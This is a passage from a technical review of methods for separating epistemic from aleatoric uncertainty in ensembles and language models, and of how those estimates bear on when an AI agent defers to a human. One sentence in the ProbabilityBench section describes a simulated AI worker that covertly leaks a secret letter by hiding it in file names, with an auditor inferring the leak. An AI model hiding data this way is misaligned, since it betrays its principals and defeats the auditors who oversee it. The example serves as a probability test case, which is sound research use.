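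Young tested this ten times with ensembles of eight small networks. Very early in training, the networks' disagreement averaged 0.231 nats, mostly left over from their random starting weights. After 3,000 times as much training, it had fallen to 0.00035 nats, while the true value stayed at 0.368. For the disagreement to match the true value, half the networks would have had to predict 90% and the other half 10%, but log loss penalises both predictions.

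The trained networks' forecasts of 50% are the best anyone could give from left-button data, and the total uncertainty is still 1 bit. Only the split is wrong, because the ensemble now classifies the whole bit as aleatoric. An agent that defers when total uncertainty is high would still ask about the right button, but one that defers only when epistemic uncertainty is high would guess.

### Disagreement left over from the starting weights

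Young's other theorem covers the opposite case, in which many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. This is closer to an ordinary deep ensemble trained on one dataset. Suppose a model has two weights and the data determine only their sum. Training corrects the sum but leaves the difference at its starting value. The difference will therefore vary across the ensemble exactly as much as it did when the weights were randomly initialized.

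For a linear model with more weights than data points, trained by gradient descent on data without noise, Young derives the disagreement at a new input x:

variance between members = α² × ‖Px‖²

Here α is the scale of the random starting weights, and P keeps only the part of x that the training data give no information about. If the designer's prior belief is that the true weights are spread around zero with scale τ, the correct variance is τ² × ‖Px‖². The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². Doubling the starting weights quadruples the reported epistemic variance, though no one's knowledge has changed. Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 weights and 20 data points, and the typical error was 1.9%. The ensemble's variance was correct only when α equaled τ.

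Young concludes that ensemble disagreement tracks the training procedure instead of the epistemic uncertainty. This is a little too strong for the linear model, where the factor (α/τ)² is the same for every input, so the ensemble gets the level of uncertainty wrong but still ranks inputs correctly. When the members collapse, neither the level nor the ranking is informative about epistemic uncertainty.

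Real ensembles fall between the two cases, because designers stop training early and tune the starting weights. The theorems rule out treating disagreement among an ensemble's members as epistemic uncertainty without a further check, though they don't establish how wrong a particular ensemble will be.

### Repairs that change where the disagreement comes from

Drawing the starting weights from the prior can fix the linear model's error. According to Young, a 2018 paper by Osband and colleagues on *randomised priors* showed that ensemble members become true samples from the posterior if each starts from such a draw and training keeps it anchored there. With α equal to τ, the formula above gives exactly the right variance. But the designer has to know τ, and for a deep network nobody knows what scale of weights represents a sensible belief about the world. A better starting point also doesn't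 help when training drives every member to the same forecast.

Fellaji and colleagues add a training penalty meant to make epistemic uncertainty as high as possible when there is no data. They report that this restored both expected trends without making the ensembles less accurate or less well calibrated. Restoring the trend with network size is weak evidence that the uncertainty estimates are right, because an exact posterior needn't follow that trend.

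Kirsch looks for the missing disagreement inside the network. If a large network is implicitly an average of smaller ones, it should be possible to separate and compare them. Kirsch reports recovering epistemic uncertainty this way from simple networks and from two modern kinds of image model. This supports the idea that averaging hides disagreement, but it doesn't establish that the smaller networks disagree by the right amount, because nothing in ordinary training makes them behave like draws from a posterior.

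### Calibrating the two parts together

Heiss and colleagues leave the ensemble as it is and rescale its outputs afterwards. A network produces a raw score for each class before converting the scores to probabilities. Let f_m be the scores of member m and f̄ the average over all members. The method replaces each member's scores with

[ f̄ + c₂ × (f_m − f̄) ] / c₁

and then averages the resulting probabilities. Raising c₁ makes every member less confident, which mainly increases the aleatoric part. Raising c₂ pushes the members further apart, which increases the epistemic part. The designer picks the pair of constants that gives the averaged forecast the lowest log loss on held-out data.

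On six text-classification tasks, this calibration method cut the loss by up to 15% compared with existing ones. Ensembles of five language models calibrated this way often beat conventionally calibrated ensembles of 50. The epistemic and aleatoric estimates also behaved more as their definitions imply. Heiss and colleagues compared ensembles trained on a tenth of the data with ensembles trained on all of it. Training on all the data lowered the epistemic estimate on all six tasks for ensembles of 50, and on five of six for ensembles of five. The aleatoric estimate did not fall consistently.

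This is the best evidence so far that an ordinary ensemble can yield two usefully different numbers. It fits Young's linear model, where the disagreement is wrong by a single constant that c₂ could in principle correct. Calibration wouldn't help with the two buttons, because the calibration score depends only on the averaged forecast, which is already right at 50%, so pushing the members apart again wouldn't improve it. Heiss and colleagues also calibrate on held-out data from the usual source, so they can't use it to determine how far the members should disagree about inputs that never occur there.

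### Training a separate estimate of ambiguity

Another approach estimates the two kinds of uncertainty with different parts of the model. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux et al., 2026) describes a text classifier that first judges a few readable attributes, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then predicts the overall rating from them. For each attribute, five small components each produce a probability. The lowest and highest probabilities form an interval, called a *credal set*, and the variance among all five is the epistemic estimate. A separate component, trained on how often human annotators disagreed, produces the aleatoric estimate.

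On restaurant reviews, the aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of up to 0.785 with annotators' uncertainty, against 0.356 for the best competing method. The component that produced the estimate had been trained on that same uncertainty, which makes the high correlation less surprising. When Mukherjee and colleagues removed the component, the correlation fell to 0.356. A version that learned ambiguity without disagreement labels reached 0.523. On a dataset of emotions in online comments, the full method reached only about 0.2.

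The epistemic estimate improved less. It correlated with the classifier's errors on the restaurant reviews at about 0.3, compared with 0.2 for an ordinary ensemble. Five varied components worked almost as well as fifteen, and making the components more alike weakened the estimate considerably.

The result agrees with the one successful pair in Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, which also combined estimates from different sources. So the 2024 finding that has held up best is that the standard formula, applied to a single set of outputs, tends to give two versions of the same number. Measuring the two kinds of uncertainty separately may still be possible, but it requires extra information about at least one of them, such as labels from several annotators or examples of unfamiliar inputs.

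Mukherjee and colleagues recommend sending cases to a human when aleatoric uncertainty is high and collecting more data when epistemic uncertainty is high, which is almost the reverse of the rule that AI safety researchers have proposed. They tested this by replacing the five most uncertain attributes in film reviews with correct values. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points when they chose the attributes by aleatoric uncertainty but by only 2 points when they chose by epistemic uncertainty, so human help improved accuracy more where the text was ambiguous. They report a similar gap for restaurant reviews, but that result is harder to interpret because those reviews have only four attributes, so replacing five should have replaced them all either way.

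### Unclear inputs and wrong models

A human's help can also be valuable because the input is unclear, and the standard decomposition counts that as aleatoric. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, separate it out:

total = residual aleatoric + specification + epistemic

*Specification uncertainty* is how much the best possible forecast would improve, on average, if the user's intention were known. It is much like the value of a clarifying question in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' measure. Residual aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain after the user explained their intention. The epistemic part is the same mutual information as before, so all the problems of estimating it remain.

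The new term, specification uncertainty, helped detect ambiguous questions, as intended. Vashurin and colleagues measured how often each part scored an ambiguous question higher than a clear one. With a small version of Google's Gemma language model, specification uncertainty did so 66% of the time, while the standard aleatoric and epistemic estimates did so 50% and 54% of the time, close to chance. On questions that the researchers had deliberately damaged, specification uncertainty scored 78%, and the standard aleatoric estimate scored only slightly less, at 74%.

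This term covers an incomplete question, not misspecification. Clarifying the question or comparing the members would not expose misspecification, which shows up in the bias, the gap between the members' central forecast and the truth. Mucsányi and colleagues could calculate the bias for ImageNet only because several people had labelled each photograph. On normal photographs, most methods' uncertainty estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.8 with this bias, so a network's overall uncertainty often rises where its forecasts are systematically wrong. For every method, the correlation fell as the photographs became more corrupted.

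## Whether repeated sampling reveals what a language model does not know

The standard decomposition needs a set of candidate models, but a language model comes as a single setting of its billions of parameters, with no posterior to inspect. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, point out that a deep ensemble would mean training several language models, and that Bayesian methods would mean changing how developers train them. Outsiders often have no access to the parameters at all, as Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*

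Substitutes for an ensemble that need less computation have done badly. Hou and colleagues put different worked examples into ChatGPT's prompt and treated each version as a separate model. The aleatoric estimate should have been much higher for ambiguous questions than for clear ones, but the gap was very small. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) trained five sets of small add-on weights for the same model, each from a different random seed, and measured how much the five versions' answers differed. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, these differences predicted wrong answers no better than chance for either of the two models they tried. The five versions share nearly all their parameters, so they may agree too much, like the ensembles in the previous section.

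Most researchers ask one model the same question many times. However many samples they draw, they learn only the model's predictive distribution, which can be the same for a coin known to be fair and one whose bias is unknown. Repeated sampling therefore measures total uncertainty, and it shows what the model does not know only when total uncertainty is a good proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

### Grouping answers by meaning

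A model that answers "Paris" one time and "France's capital is Paris" the next is uncertain only about the wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed *semantic entropy* in 2023 to deal with this. Their method samples several answers, uses a second model to check whether the two answers in each pair imply each other, and groups those that do. It then adds up the probability in each group and calculates the entropy over the groups.

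*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a model with half a billion parameters that answered a multiple-choice question five times, giving D, A, B, D and C. The four different answers have probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, so the semantic entropy is 1.92 bits. That was above the threshold of 1.34, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which correctly answered B. Yet the small model had shown no uncertainty about the individual words when it wrote "D". The scattered samples are hard to explain unless they were drawn with different settings, because a model that was certain of D would keep repeating it. Semantic entropy therefore depends partly on how the designer draws the samples.

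### Why entropy works when one answer is correct

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, worked out when a score like this should track epistemic uncertainty. They compare the model's distribution over answers, p, with the true distribution, p*:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The left side is the total uncertainty, which is the model's average log loss when the answers come from p*. The aleatoric part is the entropy of the true distribution, p*. The epistemic part is the divergence, which is the extra loss from using p instead of p*. It equals the sum, over all answers, of each answer's true probability times the logarithm of p*/p for that answer. Unlike the mutual information in earlier sections, it compares the model with the truth rather than with other candidate models.

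If only one answer is correct, the true distribution has zero entropy, and the epistemic part is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. High entropy in the model's answers then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. In the multiple-choice example, the most probable answer had 40%, so the epistemic part would have been 1.32 bits even if that answer had been correct. The correct answer had 20%, which makes the epistemic part 2.32 bits.

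Low entropy offers no such guarantee, since a model can be sure of a wrong answer. It can't do this often, though, if it performs well on average. Tomov and colleagues prove that

P(favourite is correct | low entropy) ≥ 1 − L / (−log(1 − γ) × P(low entropy))

Here L is the model's average penalty over all the questions, and γ is the smallest probability that a low-entropy forecast can give its most likely answer. Suppose "low entropy" means that this answer has a probability of at least 99%, that the model makes low-entropy forecasts on 80% of questions, and that the average penalty is 0.5 bits. Then at least 90% of those confident answers are correct. The bound applies only to the mix of questions used to calculate the average, so it doesn't help on a topic where the model usually does badly.

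Both results extend to ensembles. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, so when only one answer is correct, high mutual information also implies high epistemic uncertainty.

### Why it fails when several answers are correct

Some questions, such as which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, have several correct answers. Tomov and colleagues prove that, for such questions, no score computed from the model's answer distribution can reliably identify epistemic uncertainty. Their short proof starts with an arbitrary distribution p over K possible answers.

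1. Suppose the true distribution is exactly p. The divergence is zero, so the model has no epistemic uncertainty.
2. Suppose instead that the only correct answer is the one the model considers least likely. Its probability is at most 1/K, so the divergence is at least log K.
3. The model's distribution is p in both cases, so any score computed from p is the same in both.

For instance, a model asked to name a princess in *Frozen* might answer Elsa 67% of the time and Anna 33%. Its epistemic uncertainty is zero if those are the true proportions, but 1.6 bits if Anna is the only correct answer.

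Part of this problem exists even when only one answer is correct, because a confident right answer and a confident wrong one can have the same distribution. When several answers are correct, high entropy is also no longer guaranteed to be a bad sign. Tomov and colleagues note that the difficulty comes from not knowing how ambiguous a question is. If a designer knew that all the answers were equally likely, the divergence could be calculated exactly from p.

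Ensembles fail in a similar way. If three models are each certain of a different answer, their mutual information is as high as it can be. But if the three answers are equally likely, the averaged prediction exactly matches the true distribution, so the divergence is zero.

The proof rules out a guarantee, but a score might still be useful on the questions people ask. To find out, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They took 468 questions from the MAQA collection and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and reworded each to ask for a single answer. They then searched about 65 million passages of English Wikipedia for mentions of each answer together with the subject of the question, and had a language model check that each passage stated the fact. They treated each answer's share of the confirmed passages as its true probability. For a question about the components of the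 fire triangle, they found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, or about 35%, 36% and 28%.

The experiments tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1-8B, Gemma 3-12B and Qwen 2.5-14B, usually with 30 samples per question. The three base models were also combined into one ensemble and the three tuned models into another. The table gives the probability that a method ranks two questions in the right order of epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance. Each range runs from the worst model or ensemble to the best.

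| Method | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe of the hidden state | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Small neural probe of the hidden state | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

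The probes are small predictors that Tomov and colleagues trained to estimate epistemic uncertainty from the model's internal activations just before it starts to answer. The proof doesn't cover them, since they use more than the answer distribution, but they didn't do much better. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the scores, including entropy, tended to be higher when epistemic uncertainty was lower. This makes sense because when the true distribution is spread over many answers, a model that always gives the same answer is further from it than one whose answers vary.

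Semantic entropy was more useful with larger models on TriviaQA but less useful on MAQA. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, its score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often don't know any of the answers and scatter their guesses, so high entropy still indicates ignorance. A larger model's spread of answers is more likely to reflect the question itself.

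The paper describes the results on both ambiguous sets as close to random, which slightly understates the AmbigQA results. On the narrower task of separating questions above a low threshold of epistemic uncertainty from those below it, semantic entropy scored 0.78 on AmbigQA and 0.54 on MAQA with Gemma 3-12B. The paper attributes the higher score to the many AmbigQA questions where one answer has almost all the probability.

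### Is distance from the truth the same as ignorance?

These results depend on treating Wikipedia's frequencies as the truth a model should match. Tomov and colleagues argue that an ideal model trained on endless text would reproduce the frequencies in that text, but they concede that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies as their training data grow. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar scores, and allowing for errors in the counts made the methods look slightly worse.

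A more basic objection is that an assistant does not need to match the Wikipedia frequencies. Consider a model that always answers "heat" when asked to name one component of the fire triangle. It is never wrong, yet its divergence from those frequencies is about 2.7 bits, if each missing answer gets the 1% that Tomov and colleagues assign it. A model that guesses evenly among ten answers, seven of them wrong, has a divergence of only 1.7 bits, so the measure attributes more epistemic uncertainty to the model that is always right.

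A model can also be close to the truth by luck. The forecaster who knows nothing about the bent coin gives heads 50%, and if the coin happens to be fair, the divergence is zero. The divergence measures error and is essentially what Alamri and colleagues call bias, which nobody can compute from the models alone. So the impossibility result partly follows from the definition. It still matters for deference, because designers want an agent to hand over the decision when the agent is likely to be wrong.

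Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured success by how much accuracy improves when the model declines its most uncertain cases, which is closer to what users want. The score runs from 0 for declining at random to 1 for declining perfectly. Starting from MAQA, they wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single correct answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one with a crucial detail missing. They tested the same three tuned models as Tomov and colleagues.

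| Semantic entropy with | One correct answer | Any of several answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Semantic entropy still predicted wrong answers on questions with several valid answers for two of the three models. One possible reason is that tuned models usually repeat one answer even when several are valid, as Tomov and colleagues themselves found. Scattered answers from such a model may therefore still be a sign that it is guessing. So the finding that semantic entropy is nearly useless on MAQA applies to predicting the divergence from text frequencies, but it understates how well semantic entropy predicts wrong answers.

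Semantic entropy predicts errors less well when a question has several readings. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example of a question asking what people call it when you mix up the letters of a word, which could be answered "dyslexia" or "anagram". Even when they accepted any of the listed answers, the error rate rose steeply with semantic entropy on clear questions but hardly at all on ambiguous ones. Telling the error predictor which questions were ambiguous improved some uncertainty measures by over 10 points on the scale that Goloburda and colleagues use, expressed as a percentage. But semantic entropy is a poor way to identify those questions. With Llama 3.1-8B, it separated ambiguous questions from clear ones only 54% of the time, where 50% is chance, while a probe of the hidden state managed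 73%. They also report that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, so the dataset doesn't test only questions with one answer.

A model's probability estimates can be compared with exact answers in a simulated world built for the purpose. For *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) wrote the rules for three such worlds, hid some of the facts from the models, and calculated the probability of each outcome given the remaining facts. In one world, an AI worker leaks a secret letter half the time by placing it at a set position in a file name that is otherwise random. Suppose an auditor knows that the secret is one of eight letters and sees one of those eight in that position. The probability of seeing that particular letter is 1/8 if the worker leaked the secret and 1/26 if it did not, so the probability of a leak is 26/34, or 76%.

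Dai and colleagues scored 16 models by the divergence of their stated probabilities from these exact ones, the quantity that Tomov and colleagues call epistemic uncertainty. More data didn't always reduce it. In a simulated peer review, adding 50 labelled examples to the prompt cut the average divergence from 0.248 to 0.203 nats for Jev, a model built for such decisions, but raised it from 0.199 to 0.411 nats for GPT-5.6 Luna. The benchmark tests only stated probabilities, so it doesn't show whether repeated sampling would have detected Luna's larger error.

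### Feeding an answer back to the model

Tomov and colleagues' proof covers only scores computed from a model's answers to the original question, so it does not apply to methods that also use answers to a changed prompt. In *iterative prompting*, which Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model answers the question, then answers it again with an answer included in the prompt as a possibility. A model that knows the subject should be less likely to change its answer because of the suggestion. The score is the mutual information between successive answers, which is zero if the answers are independent.

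The coin example shows why this could work. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two models, which put the chance of heads at 90% and 10%, and treats a suggested answer as if it were a real toss. After "heads" is suggested, the entropy of the next forecast falls from 1 bit to 0.68, so successive answers share 0.32 bits of information. If the forecaster instead knows the coin is fair, the suggestion doesn't change the forecast and the score is zero. The distribution over single answers is the same in both cases, so it takes pairs of answers to tell them apart.

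Language models don't seem to treat suggestions this way. In the benchmark, iterative prompting did about as well as semantic entropy and scored no higher than 0.60 on MAQA, although its inventors designed it for questions with several answers. Tomov and colleagues blame the method's strong assumptions about how models behave, and cite research on how models handle conflicts between the prompt and what they learned in training. A model might repeat a suggestion only because it is in the prompt, whatever the model knows about the subject.

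### Varying the reading of the question

Hou and colleagues keep the model fixed and vary the question. Their method, *clarification ensembling*, has a language model write several clarifications of a request, answers each clarified version, and splits the entropy of the combined answers into two terms. The first is the expected fall in entropy from a clarifying question. Hou and colleagues call this term aleatoric, while Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call it epistemic. The second is the average uncertainty that remains once the question is clear. Hou and colleagues use this to estimate epistemic uncertainty, but they acknowledge that it departs from the usual definition and focus on the first term.

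Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, give the example of asking a model who has won the most World Series in baseball. The model always answers the New York Yankees if "who" means a team, and Yogi Berra if it means a player. If the two readings are equally likely, the total uncertainty is 1 bit. All of it comes from the ambiguity of the question, and none remains once the reading is fixed. The split would be the same if the model always named the same wrong player, so zero remaining uncertainty doesn't show that the model knows the answer.

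Walha and colleagues also replace the all-or-nothing grouping of answers with degrees of similarity. Their method records the similarity of each pair of answers in a table and computes the entropy of the table's eigenvalues, which roughly capture how many distinct meanings the answers contain. Two unrelated answers give 1 bit, as before, and two identical ones give zero. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 give 0.47 bits, whereas semantic entropy would give either zero or 1 bit.

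A model's answers may only make it harder to detect an unclear question. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, describe two ways a model's lack of knowledge distorts the first term. A model that lacks the answer under either reading may make the same guess for both, which hides the ambiguity. It may also give different answers to two clarifications that mean the same thing, which adds apparent ambiguity where there is none. Nahum and colleagues therefore group the clarifications by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups, without having the model answer any of the clarified questions.

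Across three benchmarks, the new method ranked an ambiguous request above a clear one 63.3% of the time, compared with 60.9% for methods that use answers. The gain is small and both figures are modest, but the new method used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens, and its scores correlated much less with epistemic uncertainty.

An agent that relies on a method that ignores the answers may ask its user unnecessary questions. Nahum and colleagues give the example of asking which building is the tallest in the world, where height could be measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. If the same building is tallest by both measures, their method still reports ambiguity, even though a clarifying question wouldn't change the answer. They reply that the difference may matter later in the conversation.

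Taparia and colleagues' work shows how easily uncertainty can be mislabeled. They measure what they call input ambiguity by rewording a question five times without changing its meaning and taking the semantic entropy of the answers. This measure was their best predictor of Gemma 3 27B's errors on TriviaQA, ranking a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 76% of the time. But if the rewordings all mean the same thing, the variation in the answers can't come from different readings of the question. Nahum and colleagues would count it as the model's unreliability affecting the estimate.

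A good estimate of ambiguity helps only if the model acts on it. When Goloburda and colleagues removed a crucial detail from each of their 539 questions, Llama asked for clarification 19 times, Qwen 4 times and Gemma never. Their prompt probably contributed, because it told the models to provide only the answer. No method was best for every model on a mix of clear and unclear questions, where the correct response to an unclear question was to ask for clarification. With Qwen, asking the model for the probability that its answer was correct scored 0.56, and semantic entropy scored 0.39. With Llama, asking for the probability scored 0.37, and semantic entropy scored 0.53.

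### Consistent wrong answers

Repeated sampling can also fail on a clear question with one correct answer. Taparia and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B for Walter Matthau's first film. It consistently answered *The Gangster*, but the dataset's answer is *The Kentuckian*. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero, so an agent relying on that score would not ask for help.

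*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured the problem on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Semantic entropy was only slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones, averaging 0.115 against 0.060, and it ranked a wrong answer above a right one 58% of the time. This is consistent with Tomov and colleagues' bound for questions with one answer, because the bound depends on the model doing well on average, and TruthfulQA's questions were chosen to make that difficult.

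Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* that the whole approach is flawed. Semantic entropy and related methods sort a model's outputs into clusters and measure how tightly they group, which can't show whether the main cluster is correct. Chen and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that prompt a model to judge whether its own answer is true, because these measure how closely the answer matches what the model already believes.

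They also found that the methods disagree about which questions are uncertain. On a science quiz, they compared the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. Semantic entropy and the model's own judgement of its answers shared only about 15% of their selections, compared with the 10% expected by chance. At least one of these methods must therefore be a poor guide to which questions should go to a human.

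Consistency is still evidence of correctness, though the clustering argument shows that it isn't proof. Semantic entropy did well on TriviaQA because models that answer consistently there are usually right. But its failures are concentrated on questions where the model has learned something false, and a designer who tests the trigger on ordinary trivia won't see many of these failures.

A model's hidden state may contain some of the information that repeated sampling misses. Liang and colleagues describe a mathematics question on which a small model's samples agreed on a wrong answer while its hidden state looked uncertain. On TruthfulQA, probes of the hidden state scored between 0.77 and 0.92, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy. Such probes need examples labelled right or wrong, which is the kind of outside check that Chen and colleagues recommend. The probes did poorly on MAQA and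 AmbigQA, so they are more useful for consistent errors than for ambiguity.

Comparing several models can expose errors that one model repeats. If a second model consistently answered *The Kentuckian*, each model alone would have a semantic entropy of zero, but their combined answers would have an entropy of 1 bit. *Uncovering Confident Failures* turns disagreement between models into a score by sampling a few answers from each of several models of similar size. The epistemic part of the score is the gap between how similar answers are within a model and between models. Adding it to the usual consistency score improved the prediction of errors across a range of models, most clearly on tasks with nearly unique correct answers. Chen and colleagues exempt ensembles from their criticism but consider them too expensive to train. This method avoids most of that expense by using existing models.

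*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the same approach and acknowledges two limits. Models trained on similar data may agree on an answer because they all learned the same mistake. When a question has several correct answers, models can disagree without any of them being wrong. In Tomov and colleagues' benchmark, the mutual information of three-model ensembles was an excellent guide on TriviaQA but no better than chance on MAQA, which fits the second limit.

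## What training on repeated answers can recover

Researchers use ensembles and repeated sampling to try to estimate epistemic uncertainty from models trained only to make predictions. Developers could instead train a model to report its epistemic uncertainty directly, but only if the training data contain some information about it.

Suppose every coin in one bag is fair. In a second bag, half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. Someone who tosses each coin once will see about 50% heads from either bag, however many coins they try. If they toss each coin twice, both tosses land heads 25% of the time with the fair coins and 50% of the time with coins from the second bag. Most training data resemble the single tosses, with one label for each image or one continuation for each passage of text.

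### Why a loss on single answers can't work

A second-order predictor outputs a distribution over probabilities. For the fair coins, it should put all its weight on a 50% chance of heads. For the other bag, it should put half its weight on a 0% chance and half on a 100% chance. Evidential networks are trained to output such distributions by minimising a loss.

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) showed that the proposed losses reward false certainty. The simplest one averages an ordinary penalty, such as log loss, over the probabilities the predictor reports. That average is never lower than the penalty for the average probability, so the predictor does best by putting all its weight on a single probability. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, it will report that the chance of heads is exactly 70%, with the same confidence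 as after 7,000 heads in 10,000.

Designers usually add a second penalty, multiplied by a constant λ, for reports that are far from uniform. This prevents complete certainty, but λ determines how uncertain the report is. If the designers use log loss with λ = 0.01, and 70% of the tosses in the data are heads, the best report is what a Bayesian who began with every bias equally likely would believe after seeing 70 heads in 100 tosses. The report is the same whether the data contain ten tosses or a million.

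In a 2023 sequel, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any other loss would do better. If a learner believes Q and reports R, its expected loss is

S(R, Q) = E over p from Q of ( E over y from p of L(R, y) )

Here p is a candidate probability distribution, y is an outcome and L is the loss. Because L depends only on the report and one outcome, Q affects the expected loss only through its average forecast. That average is 50% for both bags, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. Therefore, no such loss can make the honest report the single best one in both cases.

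Bengs and colleagues' negative result applies to predictions of both categories and quantities, and to any loss that compares a report with one outcome at a time. It does not apply to exact Bayesian updating, because the second-order distribution there comes from a prior rather than from a reward for reporting one. It also does not apply to a loss that uses several answers to the same question.

### Predicting pairs of answers

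Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, collect two independent answers to each question and train a model to predict both, letting it see the first before it predicts the second. They compare the model to a student who can peek at someone else's answer. A student who already knows the subject gains nothing by peeking, so the amount the model gains shows how much it didn't know. For an answer y, the measure is

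V(y) = P(y) × [ P(y again, after seeing y) − P(y) ]

The table applies this to heads for four bags of coins, assuming that the model can't tell the coins in a bag apart.

| Coins in the bag | Both tosses heads | Second heads, after seeing heads | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fair | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| Every bias equally common | 33% | 67% | 0.083 |
| Half at 90%, half at 10% | 41% | 82% | 0.16 |
| Half always heads, half always tails | 50% | 100% | 0.25 |

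In each row, V is the variance of the coins' true chances of heads. Johnson and colleagues prove that this holds in general. They call a model *second-order calibrated* if, among the inputs it treats alike, its estimates of the average of the true probabilities and of how they vary together are correct. Any model that makes calibrated predictions of pairs is second-order calibrated, and every second-order calibrated model corresponds to exactly one calibrated predictor of pairs.

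The coins at 90% and 10% also had an epistemic variance of 0.16 in the standard decomposition, but there the figure came from the candidate models the forecaster happened to hold. Here it comes from the coins. Pairs can therefore expose misspecification. If p is the true chance of a yes and q is the model's forecast, and answers y₁ and y₂ count as 1 for yes and 0 for no, then

E[ (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) ] = (p − q)²

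The product of the two answers' differences from the forecast equals, on average, the forecast's squared error, because the noise in the answers is independent and cancels. For example, an imitator that models a strictly alternating mentor as a fair coin will forecast 50% at every step. Two independent answers to the same step would always match, so the product would be 0.25 every time, revealing an error that the imitator's posterior did not show. Johnson and colleagues use products like this, computed on held-out pairs of answers, to correct a badly calibrated model's error estimates on yes-or-no questions, without assuming anything about the true probabilities.

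For answers in text, the paper defines a confidence score, C = P(y) / P(y again, after seeing y). If the model is calibrated on pairs, the chance that the true source would never give the answer y is at most 1 − C. An agent that answers only when 1 − C is below 5%, and hands over otherwise, would give answers the true source would never give at most 5% of the time. The bound can be loose. For the coins at 90% and 10%, the bound on the chance that heads is impossible is 39%, though every coin in the bag can land heads.

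### How well pairs worked

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. These labels give a good estimate of the true probabilities, so they could compare each method's epistemic variance with its actual squared error. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the centre of each image.

| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
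|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair-trained, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair-trained, network designed for uncertainty | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its reported variance didn't change. The better pair-trained network's reported uncertainty closely tracked its error on both versions, and the network classified the original photographs as accurately as the ensemble did.

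To test this on text, they trained a small language model of 19 million parameters on true statements about the digits of pi, such as "That's an even number". It saw early digits more often than late ones. For digit 2,506, which it hadn't learned, its confidence was 0.53 in a statement that the digit is even and 0.09 in one that spelled out "seven". These are close to 0.5 and 0.1, the shares of the ten digits that make each statement true, so the score reflects that a vague statement is more likely to be true than a precise one. The rate of false statements was usually a little below 1 − C, as the theorem predicts. But the model wasn't perfectly calibrated, and C sometimes exceeded 1, which should be impossible. In rare cases it reached 10,000 or more, mostly after a garbled first answer.

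The last experiment is the closest to deference. A model of 85 million parameters learned to cross a frozen lake by imitating experts who always knew which patch of ice was unsafe. None of the demonstrations showed an accident, and the model could see the patch only half the time. Ordinary imitation would lead it to cross at random when the patch was hidden. With the confidence rule, it crossed when it could see the patch and walked around the lake when it couldn't.

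### More than two answers

Pairs of answers reveal the variance of the true probabilities but not their whole distribution. Suppose half the coins in one bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. In a second bag, 36% of the coins are fair, 32% always land heads and 32% always land tails. With either bag, two tosses of the same coin both land heads 41% of the time, and three tosses all land heads 36.5% of the time. The rates first differ at four tosses, which all land heads 32.8% of the time with the first bag and 34.3% with the second. The average entropy of a coin is 0.47 bits in the first bag and 0.36 bits in the second, so pairs can't determine how many bits of uncertainty are aleatoric and how many are epistemic.

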